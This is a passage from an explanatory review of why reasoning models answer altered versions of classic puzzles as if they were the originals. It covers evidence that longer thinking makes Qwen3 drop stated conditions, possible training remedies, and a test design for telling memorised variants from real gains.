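The small gains on BrainBench are weak evidence about altered classics, since most of its questions have no famous original. They also amount to only about ten answers out of 300 for each model. Tang describes larger effects within categories. For example, thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 26.7 points on questions about social intentions and lowered it by the same amount on questions about simple physics. But each category has only five questions, so with three runs per question, 26.7 points is 4 answers out of 15. (Ten runs per question couldn't produce this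 figure, which helps to settle how often Tang ran the test.) Changes of that size can easily arise by chance.

Malek and colleagues' results are another reason not to blame every failure on the classic puzzle. On 64 trivialised puzzles, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 36%, while the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 53%. When the researchers retold the puzzles so that they no longer resembled the classics, the gap grew from 17 to 22 points. Something other than the familiar wording must therefore account for most of it.

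Newer models may benefit more from thinking, but there is no direct test of this. Fascendini and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 only with thinking off, and it scored lowest of the models in their study on the altered riddles.

### Conditions that a model restates and then drops

The Qwen3 results are puzzling because more thinking should give a model more chances to notice a changed fact. By Jang and colleagues' measure, Qwen3-32B took in the conditions in 84% of its attempts without thinking and 96% with it. Of the attempts in which it took in the conditions, 74% were correct without thinking and 38% with it. Longer reasoning gives a model more room to restate the conditions, so the first difference may partly reflect the length of the text. The fall in correct answers is much harder to explain by length.

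One of the puzzles is based on Fibonacci's rabbits, in which a pair has young every month, the young breed in turn, and the population grows in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so there is never more than one pair. The model gave this answer without thinking. With thinking enabled, it considered this reading but dismissed it as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be *temporarily* infertile, and calculated the usual sequence. Similarly, in a competition problem, models treated a number as complex although the problem defined it as a positive real number.

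Jang and colleagues describe three ways models reason themselves into abandoning a stated condition. They may consider so many interpretations that they lose track of the plain one, treat the condition as a possible typing or translation error, or attend to only part of the instructions.

An experiment that varied the length of the reasoning gives more direct evidence that the later thinking causes the errors. The researchers interrupted Qwen3-32B after a set number of tokens and made it answer immediately. The table shows its accuracy in percent on the altered and original AIME problems.

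| Thinking allowed | Altered problems | Original problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5 | 28.7 |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7 | 50.0 |
| 10,000 tokens | 36.0 | 57.4 |
| No interruption | 29.6 | 72.8 |

The more the model thought, the better it did on the original problems and the worse it did on the altered ones. On a second set of competition problems, stopping the model at 2,000 tokens also raised accuracy on the altered versions from 30.6% to 42.0% and lowered it on the originals from 85.5% to 68.0%. The model must often have been able to answer an altered problem correctly early on, then abandoned that answer. Stopping it early isn't a practical remedy, though, because a user would have to know beforehand whether a problem had been altered.

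The answer key for these mathematics problems may contain errors. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, proposed the changed conditions, and another, o4-mini, checked that the problems were valid before a person reviewed them. Yet o4-mini later solved only 19% of the altered AIME problems. It may have used the familiar method where it no longer applied, as Jang and colleagues argue, or the key may be wrong on some problems. A faulty key would lower every score, but it wouldn't easily explain why accuracy falls as the same model thinks for longer.

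Weak contextual integration explains some errors as the model giving the changed fact too little weight from the start. These results show that the model can also give the fact enough weight to reach the right answer, then reason its way back to the classic answer.

### Training as a remedy

Prompts and time limits don't change the model's weights. A more thorough remedy would be to train a model on altered problems until it stops answering the familiar versions instead.

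Yan and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning would easily achieve this. The method rewards a model for good answers, so the model must already produce some, and even the best models failed all five attempts at more than half of the altered problems. But more attempts could produce some good answers. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 77% chance of failing five times in a row but only a 4% chance of failing 64 times in a row. A warning can also help. It raised the share of altered problems that o1 solved at least once in five attempts from 43% to 57%. Developers could train a model on the correct answers with the warning removed from the prompts.

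The closest evidence about such training comes from studies with other aims. In experiments by Nezhurina and colleagues and by Yamin and colleagues, further training helped mainly on problems similar to the training examples.

In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason. They trained two small models to find a path through a branching diagram. At the first fork, the preceding steps didn't show which branch led to the goal, and the training examples contained only the successful choice. As training went on, the models became very confident at the fork, whether they chose the right branch or the wrong one. Single attempts became more accurate, but after a while the chance that at least one of many attempts would find the right path began to fall. This didn't happen when the examples worked backwards from the goal, which removed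 the fork. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could also change a model's choice, which suggests the model was relying on irrelevant cues.

A classic riddle is similar, because it usually appears with one solution and no explanation of why that method applies. The researchers didn't train on altered problems, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, training on altered riddles with one solution each could replace the old template with a new one.

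In another experiment, half of the training solutions to school mathematics problems were in words and half were computer programs. The models again lost variety over time when each problem came with only one kind of solution, but they lost much less when each problem came with both, even though the overall mix was the same. A comparable precaution for altered riddles would be to include the classic alongside every altered version, so that only the changed fact shows which solution is right.

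### Telling a learned variant from a general gain

If a trained model does better on altered problems, it may have learned the answers to particular variants, become suspicious of famous puzzles, or started to use the stated facts. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by keeping whole families of puzzles out of the training set. For example, they could train a model on altered river crossings and altered versions of the Monty Hall problem, then test it on altered weighing puzzles. The table shows what to expect if only one of the explanations is true.

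| What the model has learned | Variants used in training | New variants of the same classics | Variants of other classics | Unaltered classics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answers to particular variants | Better | No change | No change | No change |
| That certain classics need care | Better | Better | No change | No change |
| To distrust every famous puzzle | Better | Better | Better | Worse |
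| To use the stated facts | Better | Better | Better | No change |

Only the last column distinguishes a model that reads problems more carefully from one that has learned to answer as if familiar problems had been altered. Suppose that training raises accuracy on altered problems from 30% to 70% but lowers it on classics from 90% to 60%. The average of the two scores rises only from 60% to 65%, so most of the apparent improvement comes from the model treating more problems as altered. If accuracy on the classics had stayed at 90%, the average would have reached 80%.

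A model could also learn to recognise the exact wording of the classics and treat anything else as a trick question. The test should therefore include classics with harmless changes. For example, if the two cars that start 300 km apart and drive towards each other now travel at 50 and 100 km/h, they meet after two hours. A model that answers "never" has learned to respond as if the cars were driving apart.
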